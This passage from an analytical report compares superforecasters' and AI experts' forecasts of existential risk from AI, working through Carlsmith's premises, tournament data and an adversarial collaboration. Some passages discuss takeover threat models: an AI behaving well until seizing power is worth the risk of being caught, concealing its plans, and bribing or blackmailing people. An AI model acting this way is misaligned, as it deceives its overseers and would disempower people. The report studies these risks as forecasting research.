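The case for the superforecasters' 5% begins with how much a system would need to take power from everyone. Carlsmith lists several obstacles that the tournament's teams also raised, such as the need for factories and laboratories and likely human resistance. He adds that these facilities are hard to hide from companies and governments watching for attempts to take power, and that the defenders would have their own AI. A system that outperforms the best individual humans may still be unable to overcome large, well-equipped organisations.

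A trillion dollars of damage would also change how people behaved. Governments could recall products, pass laws, sign treaties or ban some kinds of system. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Another reviewer of his report compared a misaligned AI to Amazon, saying that the company's aims differ from society's but competition and law keep it in check. The reviewer acknowledged, however, that an APS system might be much smarter than everybody trying to check it.

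Carlsmith sees three main ways for correction to fail. AI may speed up its own development so much that people have too little time to learn from early failures. Safe systems may cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a competitive disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment because seizing power was not yet worth the risk of being caught, in which case early failures would reveal only the systems that tried sooner.

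Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the report, thought that an AI could do enormous damage and still be stopped only if its abilities fell within a narrow range, and that few systems would stay in that range for long. If he is right, a trillion-dollar failure is a sign that the world is already close to disempowerment. The superforecasters' 5% makes sense only if the range is wide or people respond quickly while AI is within it.

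Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a different reason to doubt that failures would scale. He accepts that power helps with many goals, but argues that this does not mean an agent will pursue power, let alone so much that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that cared somewhat about people could likewise seek some power without being willing to disempower everyone for more.

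Defenders of the argument reply that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad does not dispute such results, but says they often come from very simple systems and that none shows anything close to indifference about the fate of humanity. He also asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused on moral grounds.

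The distinction between seeking some power and seeking all of it is a good one, and it fits the view of a forecaster who expects costly failures but not disempowerment. The chatbot's answer is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model can recognise the right answer, not that it would act on it, and Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to take all power would have no reason to tell anyone. Carlsmith's fifth premise also does not require any one system to seek control of the world, because it concerns the combined effect of all of them. He observes that chimpanzees have very little power over their future even though no single human rules them.

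### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Superforecasters as a group gave the final premise 40%, but they were split. Of the 20 who gave a clear number in the first round, 11 put the chance at 75% or more and seven at 20% or less. A forecaster could give a low figure because they think AI systems in control would treat people well, or would create a future that is valuable in its own right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave the premise only 50% because he thought such systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might be better than human values. Carlsmith calls the disagreement largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

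This premise has little bearing on the tournament's gap, because the tournament's question was about extinction and people who have lost power may still be alive. Leaving the premise out reduces the ratio between Carlsmith's product and the superforecasters' from about 25 to about 10, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the disempowerment premise.

### A later deadline

The 2070 deadline probably lowers the superforecasters' forecast for disempowerment, just as the 2100 deadline lowered forecasts in the tournament. Good Judgment also collected forecasts of when AGI would arrive, and the final median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 3%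 chance of extinction alone by 2200, also assuming AGI by 2070.

Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4% (this report's calculation), more than twice the 1% they gave for existential catastrophe by 2070. The 2.4% excludes AGI that arrives after 2070, so these superforecasters apparently expected much of the danger to come after 2070, the cutoff in Carlsmith's argument.

The superforecasters gave 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith notes that both can be true because the thresholds differ, but wonders whether they differ enough to explain so large a gap. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks, so the superforecasters may have expected many systems that were powerful but narrow.

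### What other reviewers thought

Carlsmith alone cannot represent AI experts as a group, and he says most of the people he discusses the subject with share his concern. His employer also solicited reviews from other people, twelve of whom published estimates. They included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an academic computer scientist. The medians below are this report's calculations. They exclude missing answers and include Soares only for timelines, because he combined the later premises.

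| Premise | Published reviewers | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 57.5% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 85% | 40% |

The reviewers' estimates were close to the superforecasters' on the first three premises and close to or above Carlsmith's on the fourth and fifth, so the pattern does not depend on Carlsmith's personal estimates. But the reviewers were a small group, not chosen at random, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares).

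The reviewers' median overall estimate was only about 2.8%, much nearer to the superforecasters' 1% than their answers on disempowerment would suggest. The sceptics among them doubted different steps. David Wallace, a philosopher, thought APS systems by 2070 only 10% likely, but put the chance of disempowerment at 75% if there were trillion-dollar failures. Thorstad thought APS systems by 2070 75% likely, but gave only a 0.1% chance that alignment would be difficult, a premise the superforecasters thought more likely than not. When each sceptic doubts a different premise, the median for every premise can be high even though many of the reviewers think the conclusion very unlikely.

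### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the results. He had read some of the superforecasters' written arguments, and they had not persuaded him much. He was unsure how much to trust their forecasts alone on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so his estimate partly reflected that.

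Carlsmith himself raises the best reply to the first point, which is that good forecasters may be better at judging how much weight each argument deserves, even if their arguments are no better than other people's. That skill would be hard to see in a written review, so a reader who finds only familiar points in the reviews can't tell from that whether the superforecasters' numbers are better or worse than his own.

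In the first round, the ten superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median overall estimate of 0.15% (this report's calculation), lower than the 0.3% for the whole group. It would therefore also be wrong to dismiss the superforecasters' answers as the views of people who know little about AI. This doesn't show whether their judgement holds up over 50 years, which was Carlsmith's second point.

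The third point is sound in principle, because expected news should change a belief less than surprising news. To use invented numbers, suppose Carlsmith had put the risk at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters' estimate would be lower than his. If a higher estimate would have moved him up to 14%, then a lower one should move him down only to 9%, since 80% of 9 plus 20% of 14 is 10. Carlsmith thinks he would have expected the lower estimate, but he made no explicit forecast beforehand, so he cannot be sure how large his update should have been.

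## The case that arrival explains more, and how that depends on the definition of advanced AI

Arrival accounts for about a fifth of the gap when advanced AI means AGI by 2070, as the postmortem survey defined it. With an earlier deadline, or a definition based on economic growth, arrival can account for about half. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects participants' forecasts for several kinds of advanced AI, some made during the tournament and some in the survey. The ratios, products, shares and interpolated figures in this section are this report's calculations from the published medians.

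### Earlier and later deadlines

The tournament's question about whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists had the same three deadlines as its extinction question, so we can compare the forecasts date by date. We will assume for now that AI cannot cause extinction until AGI exists.

| Deadline | AGI affirmed: superforecasters | AGI affirmed: AI experts (n=5) | AI extinction: superforecasters | AI extinction: AI experts | Arrival's share of the ratio |
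|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 41% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 0.03% | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 0.38% | 3% | 7% |

The last column is in doublings, as in the AGI-by-2070 calculation. For 2030, the AI experts' probability of AGI was nine times the superforecasters' (3.2 doublings), and their probability of extinction was 200 times as high (7.6 doublings). In percentage points, averaged over the two possible orders, arrival's shares are slightly higher, at 47%, 30% and 9%.

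Arrival explains a smaller share of the gap for later deadlines because no probability can exceed 100%. Someone who expects AGI late gives a much lower figure for 2030 than someone who expects it early, but both give figures close to 100% for 2100. The extinction forecasts are far below 100%, so they can stay far apart. The superforecasters gave AGI a 74.8% chance of arriving by 2100, so even if the experts had been certain, their figure would have been only about 1.3 times as high, and arrival would have explained only 14% of the ratio between the extinction forecasts.

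Other forecasters also gave AGI a higher chance of arriving than the superforecasters did. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, defining AGI by a demanding version of the Turing test. Those chances are about 31, 3 and 1.1 times the ones the superforecasters gave on the Bostrom question.

The 7% for 2100 probably understates the importance of arrival, because it ignores how many years AGI would exist before the deadline. A simple way to include this is to assume that each year with AGI carries the same small risk of extinction. The total risk is then proportional to the number of years with AGI that a forecaster expects before 2100. Joining the published forecasts with straight lines gives about 26 years with AGI for the superforecasters and 39 for the AI experts, a ratio of 1.5. On that assumption, arrival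 accounts for about 20% of the gap by 2100, about the same as in the AGI-by-2070 calculation.

The 41% for 2030 is less reliable because it depends on five AI experts and on a superforecaster median of one in a million. The median for AGI by 2030 among experts of all kinds, 12 to 15 of whom answered, was 3%. Using that figure instead of 9% cuts arrival's share to 21%. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the five AI experts' forecasts on this question also roughly tripled, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. Arrival explains the largest share of the gap for 2030, but that gap is also the smallest in absolute terms, at only 0.02 percentage points.

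The calculation also assumes that AI extinction requires AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one team as saying that a catastrophe on this scale would probably need AGI rather than the AI available at the time, but other participants worried about narrower systems. Any risk from those systems matters most for the 2030 forecasts, because AGI seemed so unlikely by then. If the groups disagreed about that risk, part of the gap between their extinction forecasts would have nothing to do with whether AGI arrives.

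### Transformative AI

Arrival explains a larger share of the gap under the postmortem survey's other definition, even without an early deadline. Under that definition, transformative AI (TAI) is any scenario in which world output in a year exceeds 115% of its previous yearly high.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
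| Product of the two | 0.038% | 0.45% | 11.8 |

Here the groups differ more on arrival than on the risk after it. When each group's probability of arrival is multiplied by its estimate of the risk after arrival, arrival accounts for about 56% of the ratio between the two products. If the gap is measured in percentage points instead, arrival accounts for 27% or 82% of it, depending on which belief changes first, and for 54% on average. Anyone who thinks the disagreement is mainly about whether AI will transform the world can cite these figures.

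However, the products are only about a fifth of the unconditional forecasts of 0.225% and 2%. The other four fifths of the forecast risk comes from futures in which no such jump in output has happened by 2070.

Including those futures changes the result. Rearranging the law of total probability as before gives an implied risk without TAI by 2070 of 0.19% for the superforecasters and 1.8% for the AI experts. The overall gap of about 1.8 percentage points then divides as follows.

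| Source of the gap | Average over all orders | Range, depending on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 6% | −5% to 18% |
| Risk given TAI by 2070 | 11% | 4% to 17% |
| Risk without TAI by 2070 | 83% | 78% to 88% |

Arrival's share drops from about half to 6%. It can even be negative. If a superforecaster adopted the experts' 1.8% risk for futures without TAI but kept their own 1% for futures with it, they would consider TAI the safer outcome, and raising their probability of TAI would lower their estimate of the total risk.

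The 83% includes futures in which TAI arrives between 2070 and 2100, and futures in which AGI gradually replaces human workers without output ever growing by 15% in a year. It also includes futures in which an AI kills everyone before the economy has time to grow, which would not count as transformative even though it is the most extreme outcome of advanced AI.

Some of the 83% may come from TAI that arrives after 2070, which would also be a disagreement about arrival, but the survey can't show how much. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of growth of more than 15% in a year by 2100, and the AI experts gave 5%. Both figures are lower than the same group's figure for 2070, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Taking medians does not explain the inconsistency. If the same people answered both questions, as the matching numbers of respondents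 suggest, and each had given 2100 at least as high a figure as 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too.

Arrival's share of the gap depends heavily on which of these answers is used. Replacing the forecasts for 2070 with the 3% and 5% lowers arrival's share of the ratio between the products from 56% to 32%. Replacing them instead with the tournament's own forecasts of the same growth by 2100 (2.75% from the superforecasters and 25% from five AI experts) raises it to 67%. This method is weak evidence that arrival explains most of the gap, because its results range from about a third to two thirds and it covers only a fifth of the risk.

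### The same disagreement under two definitions

The AI experts gave TAI by 2070 a 15% chance and the superforecasters gave it 3.8%, a ratio of 3.9. For AGI by 2070, the forecasts were 20% and 13%, a ratio of 1.5. The gap was wider for TAI probably because the groups disagreed about what AGI would do to the economy. If TAI would require AGI, the experts' forecasts imply a 75% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would also have produced the jump in output by then. The superforecasters' forecasts imply about a 29% chance. The experts' figure is 2.6 times the superforecasters', and multiplying 2.6 by the ratio for AGI gives the ratio for TAI.

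If advanced AI means AGI, this disagreement counts as part of the risk after arrival, because it concerns the effects of a technology that already exists, but if advanced AI means TAI, it counts as part of arrival. The choice of definition adds no information about the forecasters. Much of the argument over whether arrival or danger matters more is therefore about which events count as part of arrival, and a more demanding definition includes more of them.

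One reasonable way to judge a definition is by how much of the risk depends on meeting it. AGI by 2070 covers about 60% of each group's unconditional risk and TAI by 2070 about 20%, so by this test the AGI definition is better for dividing the gap. Under that definition, arrival also explains a smaller share of the ratio between the groups' forecasts.

### How likely superforecasters thought advanced AI was

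So far the superforecasters' probability of advanced AI by 2070 has been either 13% or 3.8%. Other questions imply much higher figures.

| Kind of advanced AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A single system that passes four tests, median date | 2060 | 2046 (AI experts, n=9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% (AI experts, n=5) |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% (AI experts, n=23) |
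| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% (AI experts, n=23) |
| TAI by 2070, from Epoch's model with participants' inputs | 53% | 65% (experts in all fields) |

To pass the four tests, a system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. None of these tests requires the system to do a person's job, so a superforecaster could consistently expect such a system by 2060 while doubting that cheap AI would replace human labour by 2070.

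The superforecasters gave late dates even for a system that could pass the four tests. When the tournament closed, the median dates on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, were 2028 for a question with easier criteria and 2040 for one with harder criteria. The superforecasters therefore expected a less capable system 20 years later than Metaculus forecasters expected a more capable one. One team noticed the difference and thought Metaculus forecasters underestimated how hard it would be to get one system to do several unrelated things.

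The superforecasters' 90% interval for the arrival of the four-test system ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' ran from 2029 to 2100. Linear interpolation between the published points gives about an 80% chance of arrival by 2100 for the superforecasters and 95% for the experts. The difference in arrival forecasts would then account for about 8% of the ratio between their extinction forecasts, close to the 7% from the Bostrom question.

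The superforecasters' 20.5% on the Bostrom question is harder to reconcile with their 13% for AGI by 2070, which allows 20 more years. The Bostrom question's easier standard may explain some of the difference, and different people answered the two questions. But respondents were also inconsistent within the survey. About 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072, and two extra years cannot explain a difference that large. Among experts of all kinds, the figures were 36% and 61%.

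These inconsistencies affect the level of each group's forecasts more than the ratio between them. A straight line through the Bostrom forecasts gives about 42% for the superforecasters by 2070 and 62% for the AI experts, each roughly three times that group's survey figure for AGI. In both sets of forecasts, the experts' figure is 1.5 times the superforecasters'. The split depends on that ratio, so doubt about whether the superforecasters really believed 13% or 42% does little to raise arrival's share of the gap.

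### Dates from models

The 53% and 65% for TAI by 2070 were calculated rather than forecast directly. In May 2023 Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, released a model that estimates when TAI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* explains that the model starts with an estimate of the computing power needed to train such a system. Epoch extrapolated this from scaling laws, the regular pattern by which AI models improve as developers use more data and computing power. The model then estimates when developers will probably be able to afford that much computing power, given trends in spending, hardware and algorithms.

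Hadshar replaced some of Epoch's inputs with figures from the tournament. The experts here come from all fields, because too few AI experts answered the relevant questions.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
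| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending affected the results most, followed closely by progress in algorithms. Spending would grow about 15-fold between 2024 and 2050 at 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, and about 2,000-fold at 34%, the bottom of Epoch's. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was also well below what Epoch estimated developers had already spent on one in 2023. Several teams had seen costs level off at around $10 million and expected limited data, cheaper computing and tighter budgets at technology companies to keep costs down. Others expected competition between rich companies, or between the United States and China, to raise them.

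If superforecasters' reasoning matched Epoch's model, those who learned that spending was growing faster should expect TAI sooner. Their reasoning probably differed, since the model gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070 with their inputs, about 14 times the figure they gave directly. Hadshar warns that the model's results do not represent the participants' overall views. The definitions of TAI also differ: Epoch's model estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on a transformative task, whereas the survey required a jump in world output.

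The earlier "biological anchors" model, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, gives later dates. It also estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train TAI, but bases the amount needed on comparisons with biology. With some of the superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, it gives about a 20% chance by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 61% by 2100, with a median of about 2080. Cotra's own inputs in 2020 gave 46% by 2050, and by 2022 her median was 2040.

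Epoch's and Cotra's models may understate how much the groups disagree about arrival, because each model gives both groups the same estimate of the computing power TAI would need. In Epoch's model, the experts' 65% is only 1.2 times the superforecasters' 53%, whereas the ratio between the direct forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters is 3.9. On its own, this smaller ratio would weaken the case for arrival. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* points out that the training requirement strongly influences the result of Cotra's model, and that the tournament had no forecasts of it. A person who doubts that any amount of computing power would be enough with current methods cannot express that doubt through forecasts of spending, so both models would miss a disagreement between the groups about this.

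### Scaling and missing breakthroughs

The teams' written arguments suggest that this doubt was common. Participants who expected early dates, however, noted that the scaling hypothesis had recently become more popular. Under this hypothesis, AGI needs no further theoretical breakthrough, only more of what already works. They cited DeepMind's Gato, a single system that could do many unrelated tasks, and the latest models for generating text, code and images. One participant thought that most machine learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these achievements very unlikely by 2022. This person argued that anyone who still thought AGI was far off must be very confident in some theory of how general intelligence works.

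On the other side, one team called current AI research a dead end for AGI, and another expected that AGI would need at least one paradigm shift and probably a few. Some participants thought progress would require a much better understanding of the human mind. Others pointed out that the new systems did well where large datasets existed, and that most human behaviour has never been digitised.

Another argument was that earlier approaches to machine learning had also improved quickly before they reached their limits. Progress that follows an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, so nobody can tell from the early part when it will flatten. This is a good reason not to extend a trend by 50 years, but it is no reason to think progress will flatten soon. One of the more sceptical teams acknowledged that most of its members might be drastically underestimating the near future. It added that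 AGI could arrive this century even if some obstacles remained.

One team made a more specific argument for delay, based on driverless cars. It observed that the first 90% of that problem had taken about 10% of the work, and that each further improvement took more effort. It thought the four-test system might stall in the same way near the end. The argument seems stronger for AGI that can replace human labour, because an employer still needs the worker if the machine fails at an essential part of the job. This may help explain why superforecasters expected a system that passes the four tests decades before one that replaces workers.

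Teams also listed events outside the field that could interrupt progress, including recessions, regulation, wars and disasters unrelated to AI, though war might instead speed up development through an arms race. One team expected hackers, protesters, criminals and hostile states to slow or sometimes reverse progress by attacking AI systems, for instance by corrupting their training data. Another relayed the suggestion that humanity lives in a simulation run by an AI that might not want a rival.

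### The record of failed forecasts

Many participants distrusted forecasts of AGI because earlier ones had failed. One team noted that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that people had made optimistic predictions about it throughout that time. Two teams cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions of when technologies would arrive had often been too early. But another team recommended giving some weight to the views of Kurzweil, Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters because they had thought about the subject for so long.

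Participants who expected early dates replied that experts had recently erred in the other direction, predicting that AI would reach milestones later than it did. They also noted that the experts' own dates were getting closer, though their evidence for this was uneven. The Metaculus date for the easier kind of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022, which is a real change of opinion. One team said that surveys of researchers showed human-level AI getting about eight years closer between 2016 and 2022, but the median date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. The other six years were the time that passed between the surveys.

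The same team thought disagreement over the four-test system came mainly from the choice between these records. Some members projected from the previous year or two, while others looked at the whole history of the field. Neither record is obviously the right one, because the long history covers many methods that researchers have since abandoned and the recent one was very short in 2022.

Even if one accepts the long record, it mostly shows that people expect AI too early, which is a reason to forecast a later date rather than no AGI at all. One team cited past over-optimism to defend forecasts on the Bostrom question of close to 0% for 2030, 15% to 40% for 2050, and around 70% for 2100. Another team defended forecasts of 55%, 100% and 100% for the same dates, and thought the likeliest obstacle by 2050 or later was a non-AI catastrophe that set civilisation back by years or decades. The teams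 disagreed almost completely about 2030, but the higher forecast for 2100 was only about 1.4 times the lower one.

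## The case that the groups disagree about how fast AI overtakes human power

Two people can both expect very capable AI this century and still disagree about how soon it will have more power than humanity. The best evidence that superforecasters and experts disagree in this way comes from an adversarial collaboration that the tournament's organisers ran in April and May 2023, in which people on opposing sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

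For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were experts, mainly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The gap between the groups was therefore wider by design than in the tournament. The ratios, shares and implied risks in this section are this report's calculations from the published figures.

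Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a call with a concerned participant in which both tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which make the case for taking advanced AI seriously, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

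The debate changed few minds. Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited regulation or the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

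One sceptic who did raise their forecast, from 0.4% to 1.1%, had come to worry about the period when AI would have increasing control over people but not yet be completely superior to them. The sceptic compared this to the Thucydides trap, the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. This worry concerns the transfer of power, which may come long after AI has become very capable.

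### Agreement that capable AI is coming

The organisers also asked about a wide range of futures, as a participant had suggested. They defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and proposed that a panel of American economists judge when it had arrived. The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

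Arrival in this sense explains none of the gap, because the sceptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did. If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it becomes powerful, dividing each group's final forecast by its chance of arrival gives a risk after arrival of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. That difference, a factor of about 170, would account for the whole gap.

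The rest of the survey shows what the two groups expected to happen instead of, or in addition to, extinction. Well-being here means the median person's rating of their own life out of ten.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
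| AI reduces the population by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being below 4, because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI developed but not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |

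The concerned group expected AI to change the world more, for better as well as for worse. They gave the highest probability to a future in which most people rate their lives above 8, nearly three times the probability the sceptics gave it. The sceptics leaned towards futures more like the present. They were also more worried than the concerned group about AI making people miserable without killing them, so "sceptic" describes their view of extinction better than their view of AI in general.

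The largest practical difference is in deployment. The sceptics thought it five times as likely as the concerned did that people would build powerful AI and then not use it widely, because it cost too much or because they had agreed not to. Counting these cases as AI not arriving barely changes the split between arrival and the risk after it. The chance of powerful AI in wide use becomes roughly 70% for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned, which accounts for only about 4% of the ratio between their forecasts of existential catastrophe.

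### From capable AI to AI in charge

The organisers asked participants in what year, if ever, they would expect to agree that AI had become the main force determining the future and that its power advantage over people was at least as large as people's advantage over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The 405-year gap between these dates reflects both disagreement about speed and doubt about whether AI will overtake human power at all. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which probably means they thought it less than 50% likely at any date. Counting those answers as the latest dates can only push the group's median later.

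The Forecasting Research Institute lists why sceptics expect a long wait between powerful AI and AI in charge as an open research question. Its preliminary answer comes from participants' written reasoning and three follow-up calls with sceptics. Sceptics expected that even after AI had mastered 95% of domains, a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as with driverless cars. They also expected physical skill to lag behind thinking, since chess has often been easier for machines than picking things up, and they thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Some also expected AI to run short of useful training data. Two said they would change their views if AI could learn from sight, touch and other senses as people do, because they expected limited further gains from text.

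Other sceptics emphasised how slowly people adopt new technology. One argued that anything widely available by 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023, and said this ruled out humanoid robots that could do human-level tasks. Another described a sequence in which advanced AI takes longer to build than people expect, then takes time to become misaligned, and then takes a long time to kill everyone. They said they would think very differently about the risk if the question concerned the 22nd century or later.

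The concerned group thought the first of these stages would shorten the rest. Once AI matched human researchers, companies could run it more cheaply than they could employ people, and a very large, fast AI workforce could work on the remaining 5% of domains, where AI still did badly. One concerned participant also thought that AI would not need robots to act in the world, because it could bribe or blackmail people, or do much of what it needed through computers. A government might deliberately use an AI system to do harm and then lose control of it.

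These replies make a delay of centuries hard to defend on technical grounds. Driverless cars are a reason to add years or decades to a forecast, but the sceptics' median has AI taking charge 350 years after 2100, a gap longer than the time since the first practical steam engines. The reply about bribery is weaker as an argument that AI would cause extinction, because an AI that depends on people for physical work has a reason to keep some of them alive.

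The long delay is easier to understand if sceptics thought people or other AI systems would keep any one AI in check. Some expected AI to remain a tool, with effects comparable to the internet's. Others expected AI to pursue its own goals but stay under human control or share human values, or expected humans and machines to merge gradually. A concerned participant, asked for the sceptics' best arguments, gave perhaps the clearest version of the argument that AI would be kept in check. If AI improves smoothly, the most capable system will always have rivals that are nearly as capable. Those rivals may prefer a stable world and could, for instance, protect military computers from the leading system even if no human could.

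### Where to put the bar for arrival

As with AGI and transformative AI, the split depends on what counts as advanced. The sceptics expect a long delay before AI takes charge. That delay belongs to the conditional component if powerful AI is enough to count as advanced, and to the arrival component if AI has to take charge first.

The size of the shift depends on how likely each group thought it was that AI would take charge by 2100, but the published medians for that question are dates rather than probabilities. If we make the crude assumption that the chance is the same every year from 2023, a median of 2450 implies about a 12% chance by 2100, and a median of 2045 about 91%. The table compares these estimates with the published figures for powerful AI, and with a case in which the sceptics give AI taking charge by 2100 only a 1% chance. Every row assumes that a catastrophe requires arrival.

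| What counts as arrival by 2100 | Sceptics: arrival × risk after it | Concerned: arrival × risk after it | Arrival's share of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (published medians) | 90% × 0.13% | 88% × 23% | About 0% |
| AI takes charge, same chance every year | 12% × 1% | 91% × 22% | 40% |
| AI takes charge, sceptics' chance set at 1% | 1% × 12% | 91% × 22% | 88% |

The 12% is probably too high, since the sceptics' reasons for delay suggest that the yearly chance starts low and rises. If so, arrival accounts for more than 40% of the gap under this definition and could easily be the larger component.

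This is the best case for saying that the groups disagree about arrival, but much of that disagreement comes from defining arrival as AI overtaking human power. Whether AI does so depends partly on whether governments regulate it, companies hand over decisions to it and researchers manage to align it. People usually have these questions in mind when they ask how dangerous AI will be once it exists. If "arrival" meant an AI that was able and determined to kill everyone, nearly the whole gap would be about arrival, but that would not explain why the groups disagree.

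Even when arrival is defined as AI taking charge, a large part of the gap in the middle row comes from the risk after arrival, which the concerned group puts at more than 20 times the sceptics' estimate. Some participants didn't think AI in charge would necessarily be bad. One sceptic, given the alias Gus, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and guessed that some other sceptics would find this high. He suggested that an AI might not care about people at all and be content doing mathematics.

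In the tournament, participants with high forecasts had argued that AI could cause extinction as a side effect, in which case its indifference to people would not keep them safe. As a precedent, the concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. Some sceptics replied that violence is risky and takes a lot of resources, and that an AI trained on human writing and built on earlier, friendlier systems would pick up human values. Concerned participants answered that a system could imitate human behaviour in training without having human motives, and then act differently in a new situation. The groups disagree here about what AI would do with power, so defining its arrival more strictly doesn't remove the disagreement.

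### The next thousand years

The sceptics were much more worried about the long run. The organisers grouped six of the outcomes in the earlier table as bad: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and the two kinds of very low well-being. They then asked when, if at all, one of these would first happen in the next thousand years.

| One of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
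|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics see a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group a 40% chance. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expect about nine tenths of their risk to fall before 2100, whereas the sceptics expect about four fifths of theirs to fall after it. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when forecasts cover longer periods and a wider range of harms.

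That comparison changes both the outcomes counted and the period covered, and the two changes have different effects. The groups' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of about 167. Counting the wider list of bad outcomes by 2100 cuts the factor to 4.6, and extending the period to a thousand years then cuts it to 1.3. Most of the convergence in the ratio therefore comes from adding outcomes that people survive. In percentage points, however, the wider list increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10.

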